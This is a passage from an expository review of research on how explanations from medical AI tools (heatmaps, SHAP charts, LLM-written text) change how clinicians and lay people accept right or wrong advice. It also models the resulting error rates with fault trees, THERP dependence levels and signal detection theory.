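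Participants in the heatmap experiment also overestimated what they had learned. Baer and colleagues asked them whether they understood how the AI worked, and 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps agreed. At 70% and 55% correctness, where participants' predictions were close to guesswork, 40% and 37% still agreed. With fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. At the other correctness levels, the correlations were mostly close to zero. If a hospital surveyed its staff about an explanation, the results would therefore be least informative when the explanation was bad.

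People seem to know how well they can read an explanation, but not when they have concluded more than it supports. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists who were more confident that they understood the charts also read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. Xuan and colleagues found that people who correctly judged what an explanation showed were more confident than those who got it wrong. But for statements that the explanation did not settle, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who saw that they could not tell.

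People can also find a chart easy to read without learning where the tool fails. Of the 23 health workers who used CORONET, 18 found the SHAP chart easy to interpret. Wysocki and colleagues asked them, before and after they saw the explanations, whether they understood when and why the tool makes wrong recommendations. Thirteen gave the same answer both times, and four reported understanding less afterwards. These are self-ratings, and a lower one could be an improvement if the explanation made someone realise how little they knew about the tool.

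Sometimes people sense that a chart is wrong but do not act on it. Kaur and colleagues gave about half of their participants charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts. But they were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable, and no less willing to deploy the model.

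### Simpler displays and practice

One possible remedy is to show fewer factors. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) warns that complicated explanations can overload people and give them a false sense of understanding, and suggests that they may learn more from a simpler display, such as a short list from LIME. But a shorter list also leaves more gaps for the reader to fill, so designers need to test both what people learn from it and what they wrongly infer.

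Some changes have improved people's scores on tests of understanding. Xuan and colleagues cite an experiment with a university admissions algorithm in which people understood more when they could change the inputs and watch the result. Seeing the algorithm's inner workings also improved people's understanding, though they did not feel that they understood more. In another experiment that Xuan and colleagues cite, several counterfactuals for the same case improved understanding. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports that users of LIME and SHAP scored higher after seeing counterfactuals and cases that the model had got wrong, though some of the gain could come from practice. Six SHAP users said that the cases the model had got wrong only confused them.

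Other changes may only make people feel better informed. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) added written text to SHAP charts, and users strongly preferred the combination. The study measured how understandable people found the explanations but didn't test what they had understood, so its results can't rule out that the text strengthened the illusion of understanding.

A written tutorial is evidently not enough, since all the data scientists who could not explain the score axis had one. Experience helps more. Kaur and colleagues found that people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the flawed model. But in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, the less experienced LIME users scored higher than the more experienced ones.

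Practice with feedback looks more promising, provided that the explanations are good. In the heatmap experiment, the group with fully correct heatmaps was predicting better than chance by the seventh practice line, while the other groups did not clearly do so at any point in the 20 lines. A hospital could train staff by having them predict a tool's output for old cases before they see it, but the practice may teach them little if the tool's explanations are often wrong.

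To stop people reading too much into a chart, Xuan and colleagues suggest stating its limits or adding a second explanation that covers what the first leaves out. For example, a bar chart of important factors could include a note that a longer bar does not mean a higher risk. They did not test this, and tutorials failed to help the data scientists, which is a reason to doubt that a note alone would work.

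## Accepting or rejecting advice when the explanation is right or wrong

An explanation changes the error rate only if it changes the doctor's decision. Ideally, explanations would make doctors accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. But a doctor can also accept wrong advice because every statement in its explanation is true, or reject right advice because its explanation is nonsense.

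### The four combinations

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave a name to each combination of right or wrong advice with a good or poor explanation. They count an explanation as good if it is factually correct, whether or not it is faithful.

| Advice | Explanation | Name | What happens if the doctor goes by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | Convincing | The doctor accepts right advice |
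| Right | Poor | Confusing | The doctor rejects right advice (underreliance) |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | The doctor accepts wrong advice (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | The doctor rejects wrong advice |

They call convincing and revealing explanations "insightful" and the other two kinds "deceptive", although nobody need have meant to deceive.

Wrong advice can easily come with a factually correct explanation. Suppose a tool's advice is "pneumonia" and its explanation is that there is a hazy area at the base of the left lung. The hazy area is there, but its cause is atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A doctor who checks the explanation against the X-ray will find that it is true and may trust the advice more. To catch the error, the doctor has to consider other causes of the hazy area, which the explanation does not mention.

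An explanation can make people more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. It helps them tell right advice from wrong only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and wrong advice.

Many trials of wrong advice do not vary whether the explanation is correct, so they can't separate the four combinations. Morrison and colleagues varied it in a 2024 experiment on identifying birds. But according to Kayser and colleagues, that experiment classed explanations only as correct or incorrect and did not define what makes an explanation of wrong advice correct.

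### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues tested all four combinations on 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, the tool named one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The advice was right 70% of the time. It came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. Participants thought they were using four different AI tools, but the same network produced all the advice.

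Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. A language model trained on real radiology reports generated the text from the image and the finding the network had already predicted, so the text supported that finding whether or not the patient had it. Three experienced radiologists judged whether each piece of advice was right and rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues counted the upper half of the ratings as good and the lower half as poor.

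Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. When the advice was wrong, though, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when the text beside it was factually good than when they had no explanation.

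Poor text also persuaded people, which helped when the advice was right. In the confusing combination, where right advice came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because a poor heatmap led them to reject right advice more often than poor text did. Gains on right advice could offset the harm text did when the advice was wrong, leaving overall accuracy no lower. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30% of cases with wrong advice would lower overall accuracy by about 2.2 points, but a gain of about 3 points on the other 70% would be enough to cancel that.

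The results for heatmaps fit the table above more closely. Deceptive heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. When participants correctly rejected the advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, which suggests that a strange heatmap acted as a warning. Written explanations showed no such pattern.

Participants did best with insightful explanations that combined text and a heatmap. They were 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone and 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, although the paper elsewhere gives this last gain as 4.3. Combining the formats may help because each can expose a fault in the other. If the text describes something in the left lung and the heatmap highlights the right one, the reader has a reason to look again. Deceptive combinations seemed to lower accuracy by 3.9 points, but this result narrowly missed statistical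 significance.

These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and some of the differences were no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The benefit of text with a heatmap when both were insightful remained significant. The researchers also chose the X-rays so that explanations of every quality were well represented. The experiment therefore shows the effect of each combination, but not how often it would occur in a hospital.

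The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. On average, they ranked the tool with text highest and the tool with heatmaps lowest. They thought the heatmap tool was 17% less accurate than the text tool, although the two were equally accurate. They also spent longer on each X-ray when the tool explained its advice in text, averaging 43 seconds with or without a heatmap, compared with 36 seconds when it gave no explanation.

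### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A more recent experiment seems to show the opposite. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two scans, and typed the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One had no AI, and the others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

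- a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which lists the five most likely conditions with a short justification for each
- a chain of thought that leads to one diagnosis

Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). This difference mostly reflects the combined value of the AI's advice and its explanation. A fairer test of the explanation itself is the comparison with the group that received a single diagnosis, where the advantage was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). The list of five gave no clear benefit over having no AI.

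Spitzer and colleagues also recorded how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, they counted only its first entry.

| Format | Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 25.0% | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| List of five | 63.3% | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
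| Chain of thought | No cases | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The list stands out because radiologists followed its first entry most of the time, even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so people stop thinking of others. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first entry was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list, so the radiologists didn't need to think of other options.

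### Whether the reasoning caused the gain

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists judge when to trust the model. Their table supports this only when that reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought, about the same as with a single diagnosis and hardly any explanation (25.0% and 30.6%). They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was incorrect than when it was correct. Incorrect reasoning should have made them warier if they were using it to judge the advice. They may have recognised the right diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it.

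The model's own accuracy is another possible cause. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right in 80% of cases with the chain of thought, 75% with the single diagnosis, and 65% with the first entry on the list. So the radiologists who did best also had the most accurate advice. With 20 cases, a 5-point difference is one case. If every radiologist went from wrong to right on that case, the change would account for 5 of the 7.2 points.

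The researchers tried to separate the two causes in two ways. In one analysis, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The chain of thought still had an advantage, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times those for a single diagnosis. In the other, they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. On these cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the chain of thought had no significant advantage.

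Neither analysis settles the question. The adjustment in the first analysis can't fully correct for GPT-4 misdiagnosing different patients in each format. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with the chain of thought, five with the single diagnosis and seven with the list, and some of those patients may have been much easier to diagnose without help. The percentages in the second analysis suggest that only eight cases remained. The radiologists got nearly all of them right, so there was little room for any format to do better. A better test would show everyone the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

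It would also help to know whether the radiologists were right to hesitate. Spitzer and colleagues report that the language model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so a format could improve accuracy in this experiment just by leading radiologists to accept more advice, even if it didn't help them find any errors.

### Lay people and physicians

Two groups can respond very differently to the same kind of explanation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested AI advice about skin conditions on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Participants saw either the AI's prediction and confidence alone or the prediction with one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or text written by the language model GPT-4V.

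The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each judged 12 photographs with and without AI, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The change in percentage points depended on the explanation and on whether the AI was right:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
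| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. With each format, a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy about 1.6 times as much as a right prediction raised it, probably because most people could already answer correctly without help, so there were more correct answers to spoil than wrong answers to fix.

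Text explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they gained 4.8 points when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, text explanations would be better than the prediction alone when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (0.58 × 4.8 is about equal to 0.42 × 6.5), and worse when it was right less often.

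The text was often misleading in the sense used above. It rarely described a skin feature that was absent, but it often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. In one case the AI misclassified an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person cannot know how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have.

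Poor written explanations also persuaded people. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations, though they agreed with each other only moderately. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people did better with text than with heatmaps or similar images. As in the X-ray experiment, people seemed to respond more to having a written reason than to its quality. When the AI was wrong, text also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

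The physicians had a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 patients. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe experienced physicians as resilient because they benefited from text explanations whether or not the AI was right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they still did best with the AI's prediction alone. Explanations were therefore both less dangerous and less useful for physicians than for lay people.

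Expertise is a plausible reason for this. A physician can compare the text with what they already know, while a lay person may have only the text. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says, "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". According to VietNamNet, a Vietnamese news site, the participants who relied on the AI most were usually those who did worst without it.

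But the two groups did different tasks, and Xu and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points to wrong advice, whereas the lay people could lose nearly 70. Physicians could also gain from a wrong suggestion if it reminded them of a related condition. Some of the physicians' apparent resilience may therefore come from the difficulty of their task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, says only that the effect fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

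Even the physicians were susceptible to wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw it before making their own judgement than if they saw it afterwards.

### When the explanation is more persuasive

Two experiments from 2026 looked more closely at whether written explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used-car prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on photographs and specifications, and the researchers selected the cars so that its advice was right 75% of the time.

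Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, because most of the advice was right. There was no sign that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people became more willing to accept the overall advice. Disagreement had no effect, although the researchers had expected it to act as a warning. By design, the advice was right equally often either way, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Showing the separate conclusions raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but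 lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were meant to be. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person had a high income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The model was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the explanation style.

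Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and there was weaker evidence that the somewhat persuasive version had the same effect. The increase was smaller with the extremely persuasive version, whose exaggerated language may have put people off. That version also made people slower to decide. A plain explanation can increase reliance, and may do so more effectively than a persuasive one.

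The extra reliance was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it would explain why people followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming more accurate. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could have noticed that the explanations were misleading them, but 20 test questions each may have been too few to learn from. Doctors usually wait much longer for such feedback and sometimes never get it.

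### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from treating higher accuracy as proof that people have detected more errors. In a yes-or-no task, suppose that an explanation raises acceptance by the same amount, Δ, for right and wrong advice. If the advice is right in a share a of cases, accuracy changes by

aΔ − (1 − a)Δ = (2a − 1)Δ

With advice that is right 75% of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance by 10 points raises accuracy by 5 points, even though people get no better at spotting errors. If the advice is right half the time, the same increase in acceptance doesn't change accuracy. The gains among lay people judging moles and car buyers judging prices come mostly from accepting more advice, and the gain among radiologists may too.

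The same explanation could therefore improve decisions in an experiment but worsen them on a ward. In the earlier example of a rare condition, only 18 of 116 alarms were right. If an explanation beside every alarm raised acceptance by 10 points, doctors would accept about two more true alarms and 10 more false ones, so they would make more wrong decisions overall.

The experiments also differ in which of the four combinations people saw. Kayser and colleagues made sure that their participants saw misleading explanations, and text explanations did the most harm in those cases. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who were given a chain of thought never saw a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation. This difference is partly due to how a correct explanation was defined. Kayser and colleagues asked whether the statements were true of the X-ray, whereas a chain of thought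 that leads to a wrong diagnosis is likely to count as incorrect even if most of its statements are true.

The readers also differed. Participants in the X-ray study were competent but not specialists, roughly the group most likely to need such a tool. Experienced radiologists could diagnose many of their 20 cases without help and had more knowledge to test the reasoning against. But expertise alone does not make explanations useful, since the physicians in the dermatology study did best without them. An expert gains from an explanation only if it adds something to the advice that the expert can check, such as the location of a finding on the scan. In the X-ray study, text with a heatmap was the only format that clearly beat unexplained advice, and only when the explanation was of the same quality as the advice. This may be because the format gives the reader both a claim and a place to check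 it.

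## Calculating the error rate of the whole pipeline

A hospital can't calculate how often its final decisions will be wrong just from how often its tool gives right advice, how often the explanations are good, and how often its doctors are right when they work alone. Suppose the advice is right in 85% of cases, the explanation is good in 74%, and doctors without the tool are right 80% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 0.85 × 0.74 × 0.80, or about 50%, which would mean that about half of all decisions are wrong. Multiplying the three error rates instead gives 0.15 × 0.26 × 0.20, or about 0.8%. Neither result is close to the 11.7% error rate in the worked example below, which uses the same rates for advice and explanations.

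Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to work out how an unwanted event could happen. The event goes at the top, with its possible causes on branches below. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. Multiplying the success rates puts the three layers under an OR gate, which counts the decision as wrong whenever any layer fails, even if the doctor rejects wrong advice. Multiplying the error rates puts them under an AND gate, which counts the decision as wrong only when all three layers fail. This misses the errors doctors make by rejecting right advice that has a good explanation.

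For a yes-or-no question, a fault tree that fits the pipeline has two branches under an OR gate: the doctor accepts wrong advice, or the doctor rejects right advice. Each branch splits again according to whether the explanation is good or poor. A case can belong to only one of these four combinations, so their probabilities add up:

P(wrong decision) = Σ P(advice, explanation) × P(wrong decision | advice, explanation)

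The sum covers the four combinations, and the last term is the conditional error rate for each one.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the AI's advice is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. The explanation is good for 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. "Good" means factually correct, as in the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues.

| Advice | Explanation | Cases | Share decided wrongly | Wrong decisions |
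|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Good | 680 | 3% | 20.4 |
| Right | Poor | 170 | 10% | 17.0 |
| Wrong | Poor | 90 | 45% | 40.5 |
| Wrong | Good | 60 | 65% | 39.0 |
| All cases | | 1,000 | 11.7% | 116.9 |

Suppose that without explanations, doctors decide wrongly on 5% of cases with right advice and 50% of cases with wrong advice. That gives 42.5 + 75 = 117.5 wrong decisions, almost the same as the total of 116.9 with explanations. But doctors with explanations reject right advice less often (37.4 times instead of 42.5) and accept wrong advice more often (79.5 times instead of 75). A study that measured only overall accuracy would miss both changes and conclude that the explanations had no effect.

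The average quality of the explanations is not enough for this calculation either. If 74% of the explanations were good, for both right and wrong advice, there would be about 131 wrong decisions, because more of the wrong advice would come with a true and persuasive explanation. Raising the share to 90% for both would still leave about 126. In this example, better explanations reduce errors only if most of the improvement is in the explanations of right advice.

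### Break-even accuracy

Whether the explanations help overall depends on how accurate the tool is. They lower the error rate from 5% to 4.4% when the advice is right and raise it from 50% to 53% when the advice is wrong. If the advice is right in a share a of cases, explanations reduce the total number of errors when

0.006a > 0.03(1 − a)

which means when a is above 83.3%.

| Share of advice that is right | Errors per 1,000 without explanations | Errors per 1,000 with explanations |
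|---|---|---|
| 70% | 185.0 | 189.8 |
| 83.3% | 125.0 | 125.0 |
| 85% | 117.5 | 116.9 |
| 95% | 72.5 | 68.3 |

This is higher than the 50% that applies when explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, because here the harm per case of wrong advice is five times the benefit per case of right advice.

The calculation assumes that doctors respond to advice in the same way whatever the tool's accuracy. But they may become warier of a tool that is often wrong, so a hospital can't safely apply the conditional error rates from one tool to another.

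### When some errors cost more

A missed pneumothorax is usually worse than a false alarm, so a hospital may want to minimise the total harm from errors rather than their number. To do this, it multiplies each term in the formula by the harm that error causes. It also has to separate alarms from all-clears, because accepting a wrong all-clear causes a miss rather than a false alarm.

For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and that two tools are each right about 850 of the 1,000. The first tool misses 90 of the patients with the condition and raises 60 false alarms. The second misses only 10 but raises 140 false alarms. Suppose also that doctors respond to both tools as in the worked example, and that a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

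| Tool and explanations | Final misses | Final false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, without explanations | 50.5 | 67.0 | 572 |
| First tool, with explanations | 52.5 | 64.4 | 590 |
| Second tool, without explanations | 14.5 | 103.0 | 248 |
| Second tool, with explanations | 13.7 | 103.2 | 240 |

Explanations have the same effect on the number of errors with both tools, but they increase the total harm from errors with the first tool and reduce it with the second. With the first tool, they do more harm than good when a miss is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a false alarm, because most of that tool's wrong advice is all-clears, which the explanations make doctors more likely to accept.

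### How often the tool and the person fail together

The conditional error rates depend partly on whether the tool and the person tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose that the tool is wrong in 15% of cases and a doctor working alone is wrong in 20%. These two figures allow anything from no overlap to complete overlap, in which the doctor is wrong every time the tool is. In general, if p and q are the two error rates and J is the share of cases in which both are wrong,

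max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(p, q)

so J can be anywhere from 0% to 15%. It is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% if the errors are independent.

Errors can overlap even if neither the tool nor the doctor influences the other. Suppose that 10% of X-rays are blurred. The tool is wrong on 60% of the blurred X-rays and 10% of the clear ones, and the doctor is wrong on 65% and 15%. Their overall error rates are still 15% and 20%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 5.25% of cases, not the 3% found by multiplying the overall rates. Engineers call the blur a common cause, and in a fault tree it would appear under both the tool's errors and the doctor's.

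*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) illustrates a common cause with a technician who adjusts three settings using the same test equipment. If the technician had an independent 1% chance of getting each setting wrong, all three would be wrong one time in a million. But the technician also has a 1% chance of setting up the equipment incorrectly, which would affect all three. Given the handbook's estimates of how often the technician would become suspicious and check, all three settings would be wrong about once in 2,000 times.

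The overlap sets a practical minimum for the final error rate, because people rarely reject advice that matches their own view. When the doctor and the tool disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor has to decide which. If the doctor resolves a share d of these disagreements wrongly, the final error rate is

J + d(p + q − 2J)

A doctor who resolves disagreements by tossing a coin has an error rate of (p + q)/2, or 17.5% here, whatever the overlap. Less overlap therefore lowers the error rate only if the doctor can pick the right answer more often than chance. A doctor can also do worse with the tool than the tool would do alone.

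### Levels of dependence from nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how one operator's mistake affects the chance of the next. THERP, the technique for human error rate prediction, is a widely used method for this. Its five levels of dependence run from zero, where the first failure has no effect on the second, to complete, where the second failure always follows. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five of its formulas have the form

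P(second failure | first failure) = a + (1 − a)k

where k is the chance of the second failure on its own and a is the degree of dependence. The five values of a are 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. To apply this to the pipeline, let the tool's error come first, with a probability of 15%, and let k be the doctor's error rate of 20%. The last column of the table keeps the doctor's overall error rate at 20% and assumes that the doctor resolves a quarter of disagreements wrongly.

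| Level | Formula | Doctor wrong when tool is wrong | Both wrong | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 20.0% | 3.0% | 10.3% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 24.0% | 3.6% | 10.6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 31.4% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 60.0% | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| Complete | 1 | 100.0% | 15.0% | 16.3% |

At complete dependence, the doctor and the tool together do worse than the tool alone. The order of the two errors also matters in these formulas. If we started with the doctor's 20% error rate and assumed the tool was wrong whenever the doctor was, both would be wrong in 20% of cases, which is impossible if the tool is wrong in only 15%.

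Assuming that rare errors are independent can lead to very large underestimates of how often they occur together. Swain and Guttmann consider three tasks with error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. If the errors are independent, an operator fails all three about 1.5 times in 100 million. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the operator fails all three about 2.7 times in 100,000, which is nearly 1,800 times as often.

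The levels are rough. Swain and Guttmann described them as interim values, chosen because they gave believable answers in nuclear plants, after rejecting steps of 25%, 50% and 75% as too large. Yang and Park say the field has used them unchanged for more than 40 years. They estimated a from student operators' mistakes on a nuclear plant simulator and list eight pairs of actions, with values from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and every listed pair had at least one trial in which both actions failed, so pairs with little or no dependence may be missing. The estimates also describe one operator's successive actions, not a person reading AI advice.

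THERP has no dependence level for errors that make later errors less likely. Herberger and Boring criticise it for not covering the range of dependence consistently, and describe negative dependence, in which an error leads to a later success. An explanation can have this effect if it is so absurd that the doctor rejects the tool's wrong advice. The doctor might then be wrong less than 20% of the time when the tool is wrong, and J would fall below 3%.

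The level of dependence also doesn't show how many errors the advice caused. In the worked example without explanations, doctors decide wrongly in 50% of the cases where the advice is wrong. If k is 20%, a is (0.50 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 37.5%, between moderate and high. With explanations, a rises to about 41%. Of the 75 wrong decisions without explanations, the advice caused only 15 if doctors working alone would have been wrong in 60 of these cases because they are hard, but 45 if they would have been wrong in only 30.

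*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) covers a later nuclear method that borrows THERP's levels, and warns against applying them uncritically to anything larger than small subtasks, such as pressing buttons. For larger actions, Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence to a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Such a misunderstanding makes the next error more likely, whereas a slip by someone who understands the situation does not. A different crew may not help if it shares the misunderstanding, and new information helps only if it changes how people see the situation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since developed a model of how a first failure changes the context of later actions.

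This account fits AI explanations better than a fixed percentage does. A doctor who reads that a hazy area on an X-ray indicates pneumonia may interpret everything else with pneumonia in mind. A second doctor who reads the same explanation may do so too, so the second opinion would provide less protection than it seems to.

### Better judgement or readier acceptance

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong advice from how willing they are to accept advice in general. Imagine that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the doctor, and that right advice seems more plausible on average, with some overlap. The doctor accepts any advice above a certain level of plausibility, called the criterion. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong advice, then

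d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice the doctor accepts, F is the share of wrong advice the doctor accepts, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The distance between the two curves is d′ (d-prime), and a higher d′ means the doctor is better at telling right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and a lower c means the doctor accepts advice more readily.

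| Worked example | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 95.0% | 50.0% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| With explanations | 95.6% | 53.0% | 1.63 | −0.89 |

The explanations leave doctors' ability to spot wrong advice almost unchanged, but make them slightly more willing to accept advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on the best criterion, which is ln[(1 − a)/a]/d′ if all errors are equally bad and a is again the share of advice that is right. At 85% accuracy the best criterion is about −1.05, so doctors without explanations are too reluctant to accept advice, and explanations bring them a little closer to it. At 70% it is about −0.52, so doctors already accept advice too readily, and explanations make this worse. If accepting wrong advice is twice as bad as rejecting right advice, the best criterion at 85% accuracy rises to about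 −0.63, and explanations again move doctors further from it.

Explanations can affect doctors' decisions even when d′ does not change. In the worked example, doctors accept wrong advice 50% of the time without an explanation, 65% with a good explanation, and 45% with a poor one. The explanations help in some cases and mislead in others, and these effects nearly cancel out.

### Counting the same evidence twice

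People can also misuse good advice because they don't realise it relies on evidence they have already considered. Treating overlapping evidence as separate is called correlation neglect. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease. A blood test then gives a result that is four times as common in people with the disease, so the doctor puts the chance at 80%. The tool combines the same blood test with a heart tracing, whose result is twice as common in people without the disease, so it gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

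If the two tests are independent among people with the disease and among people without it, 67% is the right answer, because the tool has already taken all the evidence into account. But a doctor who treats the tool's answer as a separate opinion will multiply their own odds of 4 to 1 by the tool's 2 to 1 and get 8 to 1, or 89%. The tool's only new evidence was against the disease, yet its advice made the doctor more certain that the patient has it. If the hospital treats patients whose probability of disease is above 85%, this patient will be treated only because the doctor used the tool.

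*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models correlation neglect mathematically. In the model, the benefit of advice equals the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If the person and the tool share little evidence, even a weak tool helps. With more overlap, a weak tool makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently accurate one helps. With a great deal of overlap, either the person or the tool alone does better than the person with advice.

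Advice can also be worth much more when combined with other evidence than on its own. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the tool's justifies treatment alone, but the two together do. If 1% of patients have the disease and each source provides separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 20, either source alone raises the chance of disease to about 17%, while both together raise it to about 80%.

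These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't show how often doctors double-count evidence in practice. They do suggest that explanations can help, because a doctor who sees the blood test listed among the tool's reasons can avoid counting it again. An explanation that leaves out an important influence, such as the consultant's comment in the embolism example, makes double-counting more likely.

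### When disagreement reduces trust

Improving the tool can change conditional error rates, even on cases where its advice stays the same. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who ignores the tool when confident and sometimes follows it when unsure. In this model, the more often the tool contradicts the person when they are confident, the less likely they are to follow it when unsure.

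Suppose that a doctor is confident in 600 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 60 of them. In the other 400, the doctor alone would be wrong 140 times and the tool is wrong 80 times. If the share of confident cases in which the tool contradicts the doctor is m, the number of wrong final decisions in this model is

60 + 80 + m(140 − 80)

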